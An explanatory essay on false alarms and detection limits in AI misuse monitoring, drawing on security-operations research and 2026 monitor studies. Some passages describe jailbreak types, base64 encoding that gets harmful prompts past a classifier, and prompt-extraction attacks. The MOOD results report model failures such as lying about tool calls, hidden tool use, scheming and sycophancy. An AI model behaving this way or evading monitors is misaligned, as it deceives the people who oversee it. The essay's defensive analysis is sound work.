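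A more specialised service can have a higher base rate. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental-health support chatbot made by the company that employs several of them. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found signs of suicide risk or self-harm in six (1.0%). A language-model judge flagged all six, along with five of the other 594. Its false positive rate was 0.8%, but only six of its 11 alarms (54.5%) were correct.

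For weapons-related misuse, the flag rate at least limits precision, the share of alarms that are correct. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05% of queries. At most 20% of those alarms could be correct if 1 query in 10,000 really sought help with weapons, and at most 2% if 1 in 100,000 did.

### Does low precision matter?

Misuse is more common in some traffic than in the service as a whole, and there a much larger share of alarms can be correct. With 95% detection and a false positive rate of 0.1%, precision is 49% when 1 case in 1,000 is harmful and 91% when 1 in 100 is. A first detector that takes little compute can create such traffic by passing on only what looks suspicious.

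However, harmless messages in a risky field also look more like harmful ones. At its stricter setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 0.09% of ordinary coding sessions but 2.00% of harmless security requests from a test designed to find wrongful refusals. Sessions and single requests are not strictly comparable, but if the false positive rate is 22 times as high for security requests, misuse must also be about 22 times as common among them to keep precision the same.

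Another objection is that software can review the alarms, so false ones do little harm. This is sound where the harm prevented is grave and the interruption is mild. Suppose that acting on a correct alarm brings a benefit *b* and acting on a false one does harm *c*. Acting is worthwhile when precision exceeds *c*/(*b* + *c*). If stopping one harmful conversation is worth 1,000 wrongful interruptions, the break-even precision is about 0.1%, so the chat service's 0.47% is good enough.

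The harm from a false alarm and the benefit of a correct one both vary, though. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) studied monitors that interrupt a model's reasoning when they detect a likely mistake, and calculated what share of alarms must be correct for the monitor to break even. In one case the monitor would help even if more than 70% of its alarms were false, but for the small model Llama-3.1-8B, 56% to 59% had to be correct, because false alarms often disrupted its correct reasoning. A correct alarm can also be less useful than it looks. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* found that monitors flag many users whose harmful request the model was about to decline anyway.

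Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false positives but thought that misuse could be catastrophic. Automatic rerouting to Opus 5 made the blocks less disruptive for users. Even so, the company evidently considered the false alarms enough of a problem to spend several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to add detailed exemptions for harmless uses. In its tests, the new version cut biology-related rerouting by about 85%.

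### Calibrating a threshold to a guaranteed rate

Stamatis and colleagues found a smaller share of false alarms when they used a stricter threshold. They ran their judge four times on each conversation and sent clinicians the flagged conversations that Ash's own embedding-based classifier had let through. When one flag was enough, clinicians confirmed 45 of 276 cases, or 16%. When three flags were needed, they confirmed 35 of 68, or 51%. The two samples came from different months, so a change in traffic may explain part of the improvement.

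A provider can also choose the false alarm rate it will tolerate and calculate the threshold from that. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. Both need a calibration set of harmless conversations that resemble future traffic. A monitor that scores every message raises an alarm as soon as one score crosses the threshold, so the calculation uses the highest score from each conversation.

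The first method, conformal risk control, allows at most *k* of *n* harmless calibration conversations to trigger an alarm, where

(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ ε

and ε is the tolerated rate. With 9,999 conversations and a limit of 0.1%, *k* is 9. The provider sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score and flags only what exceeds it. If a new harmless conversation comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 10,000. Its chance of landing among the top ten, and so raising a false alarm, is at most 0.1%.

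That guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. The second method puts an upper confidence bound on the false positive rate and chooses a threshold that keeps this bound within the limit. For a limit of 0.01% with 95% confidence, it needs about 30,000 harmless conversations and a threshold above all their scores, whereas the first method needs 9,999 conversations.

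Schirmer and colleagues kept false alarms within the chosen limits in their tests on harmful conversations. The detection rate depended on the underlying scores. It was close to 100% with a model trained for the dataset, but stayed below 80% with a general guard model on another dataset. Neither method guarantees a detection rate when the provider uses it to limit false alarms, and neither guarantees precision, which still depends on the base rate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the chat service's precision could not exceed about 9%.

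The guarantee also disappears when the traffic differs from the calibration set. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of harmless messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of messages from another collection, LMSYS. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), a threshold chosen on one dataset flagged all 120 harmless conversations in a sample from another. The rate can also be lower than intended. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, two systems set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat refused only 0.073% and 0.038% of real traffic.

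Calibrating on the service's own conversations avoids this mismatch, but somebody has to check that they are harmless. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, an unchecked sample of 30,000 will contain about three harmful conversations, probably with some of the highest scores. A threshold set above every score in the sample would miss any attack that scores no higher than those three.

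## What happens to the people who review the alarms?

Someone has to read a monitor's alarms and decide what to do about them. If the monitor detects a share *D* of the harmful cases and the reviewer acts on a share *r* of the correct alarms, together they catch *D* × *r* of the harmful cases. Even a monitor with a 95% detection rate is therefore of little use if the reviewer has stopped paying attention.

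Alert fatigue occurs when people who review many false alarms stop trusting the alarms and pay less attention to them. In the usual account, reviewers come to expect false alarms, inspect each one less closely, and eventually miss a real one. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) retells the standard example, that of the American retailer Target. Months before attackers stole its customers' card data in 2013, Target had installed a $1.6 million detection tool. The tool detected the attackers' malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which ignored it. Target's staff had also switched off a function that would have deleted the malware automatically. Distrust of alarms is a plausible explanation for both decisions, but one breach is not enough to establish it.

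### Do false alarms make people careless?

When Axelsson wrote in 2000, nobody had run experiments on this question in intrusion detection, so he borrowed from research on power stations, paper mills and large ships. He concluded that by the time half of a device's alarms are false, most operators will have lost faith in it completely. He thought the proportion of false alarms matters even when there are few alarms. A security officer with three alarms a day has time to investigate them all, but will learn to ignore them if they are usually false. He also repeated advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

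Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, later ran such an experiment. Volunteers at one American university played junior analysts and each decided whether to escalate about 50 alarms to a senior colleague. Every alarm concerned "impossible travel", in which one user logs in from, say, Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. Half the alarms were false for 25 volunteers, and 86% were false for the other 26. None of the volunteers knew the false alarm rate or learned whether their answers were right.

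| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true alarms escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Share of escalations that were correct (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Share of all decisions that were correct (median) | 74% | 76% |
| Average time per alarm | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The base rate alone would produce most of the fall from 80% to 33%. Somebody who escalates 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones in both groups will be right in 80% of escalations in the first and 39% in the second. The extra time is more informative, because people with more false alarms inspected each alarm for longer, which contradicts the usual account. They escalated a lower average share of true alarms (69% against 78%), but in groups this small the difference could be chance. The session lasted less than an hour, which is hardly long enough to tire anybody.

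Earlier experiments summarised by Layman and Roden help explain when people give up. Operators who were told that a system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time acted on about that share of its alarms. They took longer over an unreliable system's alarms because they checked them. But when the system gave them too little information to check an alarm, they tended to act on all of them or none. At the invented chat service of the previous section, 8.7% of alarms are correct. If its reviewers acted on the same share of alarms, and could not tell correct alarms from false ones, they would act on about 83 of the day's 950 correct alarms.

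Most of the evidence on working analysts comes from their own reports rather than from measurements of what they miss. In a survey of 20 analysts by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. Vectra AI, which sells detection tools, reports in *How to reduce false positives across your detection stack* that the share of SANS survey respondents who encounter false positives "very frequently" rose from 13% to 20% in the year to 2025.

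Overloaded analysts cope by using rules that suppress whole classes of alarm, skimming by severity, and relying heavily on the detection tool's severity scores, according to the research survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). All of these habits help an attacker who triggers only minor alarms. The suppression rules may also be hard to remove, since *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that such exceptions accumulate and persist in repositories of detection rules.

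### What analysts mean by a false alarm

One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". That figure was one person's estimate, though it is often presented as a measurement. The researchers also interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centres, and the interviews showed that most of these alarms were not detector errors. Analysts called them benign triggers, meaning that the activity matches the rule but has a legitimate explanation. One customer sold drop tables, a kind of folding table, and every sale set off the alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also the command that deletes a table from a database. The analysts could not switch the rule off because a real attack would look the same.

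*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analyses 115 million network alerts that the security centre of an American supercomputing facility collected between 2018 and 2022. Benign triggers made up 49% of the alerts, at least 27% came from real attacks that failed, and only 0.01% came from attacks that succeeded. The centre had nine staff and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. If each alert took 21.4 seconds to review, as it did for Layman and Roden's slower group, nine people doing nothing else for eight hours would get through about 12,000. From 2020, a router handled some of the alerts automatically.

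Benign triggers should be even more common in conversations. When a novelist asks how a character might poison somebody, the monitor correctly flags the message as being about poisoning. Retraining it on such examples as "harmless" may make it miss a poisoner who asks in the same words. The security centre could not silence its rule about tables for a similar reason. The reviewer needs information that separates the two cases, which the alarm often lacks.

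### The semantic gap

In their 2010 paper, Sommer and Paxson called this difficulty the semantic gap, the difference between knowing that activity is unusual and knowing that it is an attack and understanding what it means. A detector may correctly report that a machine's web traffic did not match the normal profile. Most of the work is still left to the analyst, who has to find out what was different, whether it matters and whether the site's policy forbids it.

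Commercial products with fixed signatures can also leave analysts without an adequate explanation of an alarm. Analysts complained to Alahmadi and colleagues about tools that came with a one-sentence description and no access to the detection logic. One said he could not have "high respect" for a detector that didn't show why it had fired, though he did respect alarms that combined several sources of evidence. Another considered his own team's rules effective, partly because the team had written them and knew exactly what each was for.

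Even experienced people struggle to supply the missing explanation. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 analysts at a European security centre on six cases from its own records, two of them real threats. The analysts had half an hour and their normal tools. Of their 72 verdicts, 60 were correct, but they gave a valid reason for only 22 of those 60. For one false alarm, caused by software developers' ordinary traffic, 11 analysts reached the right verdict but only one could explain why. Some repeated the alarm's name as their explanation. The analysts did slightly worse on the real threats (19 of 24 correct) than on the false alarms (41 of 48).

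Several analysts blamed missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or in the database of the company's machines, and they had failed to find it in time. By contrast, all 12 correctly dismissed an alarm caused by a scheduled security scan, and eight explained it properly, because the database identified the scanner. Twelve people at one centre can't represent the whole profession, but their difficulties suggest that an alarm should come with the relevant facts.

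An alarm that reports only an embedding distance leaves the reviewer in the same position. The reviewer cannot tell from "Mahalanobis distance 41, threshold 38" whether the user wrote in Icelandic, pasted in a table or asked how to make a nerve agent. A similarity store is more useful because it can show the known jailbreak that the message resembles, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the resemblance is in the harmful part. The most useful alarm names the policy at issue and quotes the passage that seems to break it, so that a reviewer can reject a false alarm in seconds.

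A monitor's explanation can be wrong too, and asking for one changes its decisions. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on detecting misbehaviour in the work of other AI models. In one version of the test, a monitor that reported misbehaviour also had to quote evidence for it. On explicit safety violations, this reduced misses but sharply increased false alarms. The researchers suspect that monitors over-interpret alarming text that is easy to quote. An embedding-based monitor avoids this problem if a second system writes the explanation after the decision, but that explanation may have little to do with why the alarm went off.

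### Grouping, correlating and waiting

Many alarms can have one cause, so an obvious remedy is to group them. In one break-in that Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed, an attacker took over a database server and used it to attack other machines. This set off about 1,100 alarms, of which 1,069 were for the same kind of login attempt. If the alarms are grouped under the server's name, the analyst has one decision to make. Grouping also helps when a misconfigured program sets off the same false alarm every minute, and the analyst can often fix the cause. Grouping saves reading time, but the analyst still has to work out whether the group is an attack.

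Better rules prevent some alarms. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules create much more work when they do not limit repeated alerts or do not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Rules that match a general characteristic to catch more attacks also add to the workload. One security centre applied the paper's design principles and reduced its workload without losing coverage.

Correlation goes further by combining weak signals from different detectors. At a company with more than 50,000 employees, Roelofs (2024) trained a model on the combined alerts and found all 592 attacks with only two false positives. But such a model can only find attacks that triggered alerts. The supercomputing centre's network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in its records for 2018 to 2022.

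The defender can also wait for more evidence. At the chat service, a single alarm has an 8.7% chance of being correct if the false positive rate is 0.1%. A second, independent alarm would multiply the odds of harm by 950 and raise that chance to about 99%. But alarms on the same account are rarely independent. For example, a novelist whose draft sets off one false alarm will probably set off another with the next chapter.

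*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats the length of the wait as an optimisation problem. The best policy was too complicated for many organisations to use, so the paper also derives a simpler, short-sighted rule for how long to wait after a signal. In simulations this rule performed much like the best policy and better than common alternatives, including "*m*-strike" policies, which count alarms up to a fixed number. Waiting is reasonable when an intruder needs days to explore a network, but it is a poor choice when the answer to a single request would do the damage, unless the provider withholds that answer in the meantime.

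### When the alarm is about a conversation

Providers such as OpenAI also ask people to judge alarms. In the study of the support chatbot Ash, clinicians confirmed only about half of the flagged conversations they read, even at the stricter threshold. Axelsson expected operators to have lost faith in the alarms at close to that rate.

With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the invented chat service has about 10,950 alarms a day. If a reviewer needs five minutes to read a conversation and decide, each day's alarms take 912 hours to review, which would require 114 people working eight-hour days without a break. At 0.01%, it would require about 20 people. Conversations also take longer to check than impossible travel alarms, because the harmful part may be one sentence in forty pages.

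Chat reviewers can check less than security analysts can. An analyst can look up whether a scan was scheduled or ask the customer whether a server has changed. Alahmadi and colleagues describe an analyst who looked into a suspicious stream of outgoing connections and found that the customer had just bought the company receiving them. A chat reviewer who wants to know whether a user really works in a toxicology laboratory usually has only the user's word. If the provider verified some professionals in advance, reviewers could consult that record, much as the 12 analysts with the scheduled scan used the database of machines.

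Uncertain reviewers tend to escalate. Analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they pass on many doubtful alarms because a missed attack could make them look incompetent or bring a fine. A volunteer in Layman and Roden's experiment escalated many more alarms than seemed justified, for fear of overlooking a threat. A needless warning wastes some of a network security customer's time, but a needless escalation in chat monitoring can do more harm. The user may lose an account or, if the provider refers the case to the police, be questioned about a piece of fiction. A provider that punishes its reviewers only for missed threats should expect many needless escalations.

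A false alarm harms the user even if the reviewer dismisses it, because a stranger has read the conversation. At the 0.1% rate, reviewers would read about ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, or 3.6 million harmless conversations a year. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and the conversations that resemble misuse or crisis are likely to be among the most private. Any estimate of whether acting on an alarm is worthwhile should include this loss of privacy as well as the interruption that a false alarm causes.

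Some remedies for fatigue further reduce users' privacy. To correlate alarms or wait for a second one, the provider has to keep a user's conversations and link them, and a reviewer who judges the whole account reads far more than one who judges a single message. Showing reviewers only the flagged passage, with names removed, protects the user's privacy better but removes context that might have cleared the user. Network analysts face this problem with encrypted traffic, where they may receive an alarm but be unable to read what caused it.

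### Can a language model do the first review?

A language model does not get bored, and it can read every alarm in full. Some results from network security are encouraging. According to *CORTEX* (2025), an earlier system called AACT learned from analysts' past actions to close harmless alerts and escalate critical ones, which reduced their workload with few misses. The security company Sophos used a language model to label unusual commands from a stream of more than 50 million a day, and reports that the model was almost always right when it called a command benign. These systems had plenty of evidence for the decisions they imitated or the commands they recognised, but harmful intent in a conversation is harder to establish.

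*AutoMonitor-Bench* measured missed misbehaviour and false alarms on 3,010 examples, half of them containing misbehaviour. The examples were answers, code and reasoning by AI models, so the results bear only indirectly on users' requests. The best models missed fewer than 10% of the bad cases and the worst missed about 70%. Models that missed less generally raised more false alarms (correlation −0.54), so some of the apparent difference in skill comes from some models being more cautious.

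Further training helped within narrow limits. After the researchers trained a small model on insecure code and other explicit violations in programming tasks, the share of such cases it missed fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms. But the trained model missed 86% of the programming cases where an AI had exploited a loophole in its task. A provider that trains a first reviewer on last year's flagged conversations may likewise get one that reliably catches the kinds of misuse in those conversations but misses other kinds.

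Suppose that a language model reviews the chat service's 10,950 daily alarms, passing on 90% of the correct ones and dismissing 90% of the false ones. Human reviewers then receive 855 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so precision rises from 8.7% to 46%. Users also benefit because strangers read far fewer of their private conversations. But the model dismisses 95 harmful conversations a day that the monitor had caught, and no person will see them. The figures are also optimistic, because the model may not easily recognise the monitor's mistakes. If both react to the vocabulary of poisoning, they will tend to make the same ones.

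The experiments on trust suggest that if the model's recommendations are usually right, the remaining reviewers will usually follow them, even when they are wrong. A fluent summary could make this worse by giving the reviewer a reason to stop reading. So far, analysts seem to want more modest help. *REFINE* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which analysts used language models mainly to understand alerts and seldom to decide what to do about them.

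A provider can find out what the first reviewer misses only if people also read some of the alarms it dismisses. In the example, about 1% of those are harmful, so a random daily sample of 300 would contain about three. One day's sample is too small to measure the miss rate well, but a month of samples would show whether it is getting worse. Almost all the sampled conversations would belong to harmless people, so this check also intrudes on their privacy.

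## Can a monitor recognise a kind of attack it has never seen?

Checking a sample of dismissed alarms cannot uncover an attack that never raised an alarm. New kinds of attack are especially likely to raise no alarm, because the monitor's developers had no examples of them. The main hope for anomaly detection was that it would catch such attacks. Sommer and Paxson's 2010 paper, *Outside the Closed World*, explains why learned detectors seldom catch them.

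### The closed-world argument

Their argument starts from the observation that machine learning is good at finding similarities. An online shop recommends books by finding customers with similar tastes. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, then classifies a new message by which of the two it resembles. But a detector of new attacks has examples only of normal activity, and it has to recognise activity that resembles none of them.

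Such a detector assumes that anything outside its examples of normal activity is an attack, which is known as the closed-world assumption. This works only if the examples cover almost everything harmless, and they can leave out very little when attacks are rare. At the invented chat service, a model of normality that left out 0.1% of harmless conversations would produce about ten false alarms for every correct one.

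Sommer and Paxson doubted that anyone could build a model that complete, because normal network traffic is too varied. Even on a single network, the volume of data, the length of connections and the mix of applications vary widely within seconds or hours. Averages over days or weeks are steadier, but a brief attack hardly affects them. Sommer and Paxson concluded that learned detectors are better suited to finding variants of known attacks than new ones.

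This argument is not a proof, because how complete the model must be depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept, and how varied the traffic is depends on what the detector measures. Two harmless messages can differ in every word and still mean the same thing, so traffic may vary less when the detector measures meaning rather than wording.

### What embeddings change

Embeddings mainly weaken the premise about variety. An embedding model learns from far more text than any provider's collection of harmless messages, so it can place an unfamiliar wording near a familiar one, and each harmless example covers more of normal use. For the same reason, embeddings widen the range of attacks that count as variants. But embeddings are not evidence that an unusual message is harmful, so the closed-world assumption is as doubtful for conversations as it was for networks.

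Normal chat traffic is also more varied than researchers' collections suggest. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 800 harmless and 800 harmful stored prompts. They set its threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. At that threshold, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the chat model. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts instead controlled false alarms better but created large gaps in detecting some kinds of jailbreak.

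### A detector that learns only from safe prompts

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) challenges Sommer and Paxson most directly. Its detector, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe prompts in public collections and no harmful ones.

T3 embeds each new prompt with three different models. In each model's embedding space, it draws a ball around every stored safe prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's *k*-th nearest safe neighbour. The balls are small where safe prompts are crowded and large where they are sparse, so a prompt on an obscure subject can lie further from its neighbours and still look normal. T3 then records whether the new prompt falls inside any ball, and how many balls contain it.

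It then draws a ball around the new prompt itself, extending to the *k*-th nearest of the other prompts in the same test batch. It records what share of the safe prompts lie inside the ball, and whether any do. With four statistics in each of three spaces, each prompt has 12 numbers. T3 fits a density model to the numbers from safe prompts, and flags a prompt whose numbers are improbable under that model.

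The paper's main figures appear to be the share of harmful prompts that a detector misses when it flags 5% of harmless ones, although the paper describes them as false positive rates at 95% detection. For a test with 46 attacks and 250 harmless prompts, it reports 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 and cannot be a share of 250. Several other results also correspond to a whole number of harmful prompts. The table below follows this interpretation and uses the better of T3's two versions on each test.

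| Benchmark | Harmful prompts missed by T3 | Missed by the best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| PolyGuard (violations of workplace policies) | 0.4% | 74.2% |
| AdvBench (direct harmful requests) | 15.8% | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4% | 66.9% |
| HarmBench | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| BeaverTails | 78.5% | 72.7% |
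| XSTest | 81.4% | 73.8% |

The paper claims state-of-the-art performance across 18 benchmarks. T3 beat every competitor on ten of the eleven tests of toxic language and policy violations, often by a huge margin, but on only three of the six adversarial benchmarks. These results allow a 5% false positive rate, which would mean about 500,000 false alarms a day at the chat service.

T3 may do worse in live use because two of its four statistics depend on the rest of the batch. When Ganguly and colleagues removed those two, the error rate on four tests rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%. In a batch with many similar attacks, each attack has other attacks close by, so the ball around it is small and probably contains no safe prompts. In live traffic with one attack in 10,000 messages, nearly all of an attack's nearest neighbours would be harmless, so the ball would be larger and would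 probably contain safe prompts, which would make the attack look more normal.

### Must a harmful prompt be unusual?

Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts must depart from typical language to exploit a model's weaknesses. Like Denning's premise about computer intrusions, this is a claim about attackers. Its hardest tests should be those in which safe and harmful prompts resemble each other.

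OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous enough for chat models to refuse them, along with toxic prompts that models should refuse. Ganguly and colleagues refitted T3 for this test on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own harmless prompts. T3 missed 22.2% of the toxic prompts, while the guard model Llama Guard missed 14.8%. The result shows that T3 can learn to accept alarming but harmless questions when it has thousands of examples, but not how many such questions the general version would flag.

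The WildGuardMix test was also easier than it looks. Some of the dataset's harmless prompts imitate the style of a jailbreak, but Ganguly and colleagues counted those prompts as harmful and took the harmless half of the test from the ordinary instruction collections that T3 learns from. A detector that flagged every elaborate role-play, innocent or not, would therefore have received full credit. Even so, T3 missed 36.6% of the prompts it was supposed to flag in the human-labelled portion.

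Simpler detectors in the same paper give clearer evidence against the premise. On AdvBench, the Mahalanobis distance from safe prompts had an AUC of 0.27, so a random harmless prompt was more unusual than a random harmful one 73% of the time. On BeaverTails, the distance to the nearest safe prompts had an AUC of 0.22, so harmful prompts again tended to look more ordinary than safe ones. With T3's richer statistics, harmful prompts tended to look more unusual on both benchmarks, so how unusual a prompt looks depends heavily on how the detector measures it.

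The premise also failed when Ganguly and colleagues compared preferred and rejected replies from a collection of human preferences. No method did much better than chance. The replies in a pair sometimes differed by a single word, and the supposedly safe ones contained a lot of profanity. The researchers reasonably blame the unsuitable safe examples, but a provider that learns what is normal from its own traffic could have the same problem.

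T3 worked much better against HILL, a jailbreak method that turns a harmful demand into a student's innocent-sounding question. It caught 44 of 46 such prompts, apparently with a 5% false positive rate, so an attack that looks ordinary to a person may still be unusual in an embedding. However, the harmless prompts in this test came from Dolly, and nobody checked whether T3 would also flag real students asking about chemistry.

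*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) describes another detector that needs no harmful examples. It takes the activations of 200 safe prompts, finds the direction in which they vary most, and measures the angle between that direction and each new prompt's activations. An unusually large or small angle raises the score. The detector perfectly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with aggressive wording, and its AUC for harmful against normal prompts was at least 0.937 on all six model variants.

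However, the harmful prompts were far more alike than the normal ones. Their angles had a standard deviation of about 0.03 radians, against 0.27 for the normal prompts. If all harmful prompts get nearly the same score, an AUC of 0.937 means that about 6% of normal prompts score higher, so the detector has to wrongly flag those 6% to catch the harmful group. A similarity store would also need only a few known examples to locate such a compact group. The finding therefore fits Sommer and Paxson's view better than the detector's design suggests.

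### Seven failures kept out of training

Public test sets cannot show how an existing guard model handles new attacks, because its developers may have trained it on similar ones. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training new monitors on 85,164 labelled conversations that left out seven kinds of failure. Only one of the seven, jailbreaks, is an attack by a user. The others are misbehaviour by the model, such as lying about a failed tool call, so the benchmark, called MOOD, tests how monitors handle new kinds of failure in general, not only new attacks.

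The researchers added two anomaly detectors to a guard model. One uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. The other measures the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations from those of safe conversations. The combined score is

*S*(*x*) = *S*_guard(*x*) + λ *S*_anomaly(*x*),

where λ is as large as possible without reducing the detection of familiar unsafe conversations. Every threshold allows 1% false positives on familiar safe conversations. The table gives detection rates for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters.

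| Type of conversation | Guard model | With Mahalanobis | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
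| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Adding the anomaly detectors raises average detection of the seven unfamiliar types from 31.3% to 39.2%, and jailbreaks account for much of this gain. The monitor caught almost none of the insecure code or the deception involving tools, with or without the detectors. The paper's headline figures, a rise from 39% to 45%, also include the familiar conversations in the first row.

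Feng and colleagues partly explain the pattern. A sycophantic reply contains flattery throughout, so its average perplexity is high. A lie about a failed tool call may take only a few words, which have little effect on the average over the whole conversation. The guard model's activations may also lose distinctions that its training did not require. Most familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. The Mahalanobis detector gave the largest relative improvements on types that lay far from that line, although detection of insecure code rose only from zero to just above zero.

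The gain also depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. Adding the Mahalanobis detector raised the headline average by 12 percentage points when the false-alarm limit was 2%, but the three combinations gained only 1 to 2 points when it was 0.5%. A large chat service needs a limit of 0.1% or lower. MOOD has too few familiar safe conversations to measure performance at that level, since 0.1% of its 2,160 is about two conversations.

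### The price of flagging the unfamiliar

Limiting a monitor's false positives on familiar conversations does not limit them on unfamiliar ones. To measure this, Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, which was rare in the training data.

| Monitor | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% |
| Guard model with perplexity | 10.9% |
| Guard model with Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
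| Guard model with both detectors | 97.8% |
| Guard model with Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

If one in a thousand conversations at the invented chat service were in Swahili, the Mahalanobis monitor would raise 9,840 false alarms a day about them. Nearly every Swahili speaker would trigger it, so the false alarms would fall heavily on one group of users. Adding 20 harmless examples cut the false-alarm rate to 7.6% and left average detection at 44.8%, but that rate is still far above the intended 1%. The provider also has to notice the problem before it can collect the examples, and other unfamiliar kinds of harmless text could each need their own.

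MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so we don't know whether the repaired monitor would catch an attack in Swahili. The guard model's perfect score doesn't show that it would catch one either, since a monitor that ignored Swahili would also raise no false alarms. T3, which Ganguly and colleagues say learned from English text alone, had an AUC of about 0.98 in each of 14 languages. But the harmless prompts in those tests came from T3's own safe collection. If they were in English, part of the score may come from recognising a foreign language rather than harm.

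### Training on more kinds of failure

A developer can instead train the guard model on more kinds of known failure and hope that it generalises. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding six of the seven unfamiliar types to the training data and testing on the seventh. With Gemma 2 9B, average detection across the seven held-out types was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the anomaly detectors with the original training data. Broader training also did better on average with each of the five other base models.

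The comparison overstates the benefit of broader training, because some of the types are related. For example, training on one kind of deception involving tools helped the monitor recognise the other. To separate this effect from a general benefit of variety, the researchers also trained guard models on one extra type each, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. A single model trained on all the extra types caught 82% of scheming, compared with 58% for this group, but only 61% of jailbreaks, compared with 69%. Detection of insecure code remained very low, at 1.9%. More variety therefore helps mainly when the new failure has something in common with an old one, as Sommer and Paxson would have expected.

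Experiments that hold out whole types of jailbreak support the same conclusion. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on every type except one and tested it on the missing type.

| Type kept out of training | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Claiming to be in an unrestricted "sudo" mode | 100% |
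| Telling the model to act as a superior model | 100% |
| Asking the model to simulate a jailbreak | 96% |
| Asking the model to play a character | 96% |
| Making an ethical appeal | 92% |

The first three types all claim special privileges, so the training data contained attacks similar to each of them. Ethical appeals differed most from the other types and had the lowest detection rate. Even these may not have been entirely new to the classifier. Another model had assigned most of the type labels, with just over 80% accuracy, so some examples of the type meant to be excluded probably stayed in the training set. Jailbreaks of different types also share vocabulary, such as references to OpenAI and to ethics.

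Detection of unseen attacks can be nearly perfect when they have the same goal as the attacks used in training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector of attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, using four families of attack that generate these attempts in different ways. It left each family out of training in turn, and the detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false alarms. Each test had about 1,000 harmless prompts, so the result is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 0.3%.

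A classifier can still miss a familiar kind of request when it is disguised. *Reflex-Guard* caught all 60 harmful prompts that had strings of noise added to them, a type of attack outside its training data. It caught only 7 of 100 harmful prompts encoded in base64, but caught all 100 once a preliminary step had decoded the text. Decoding put the prompts into a form the classifier could already recognise, without making it flag everything unusual. This works only for encodings that the developers anticipate.

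### Which kinds of novelty can a monitor catch?

A monitor has a good chance of catching a new attack that shares its goal or much of its wording with known ones. For these attacks, a classifier trained on varied examples usually does better than an anomaly detector, and it avoids flagging harmless text just because it is unfamiliar. Sommer and Paxson's conclusion has therefore held up well, although embeddings have greatly broadened what counts as a variant.

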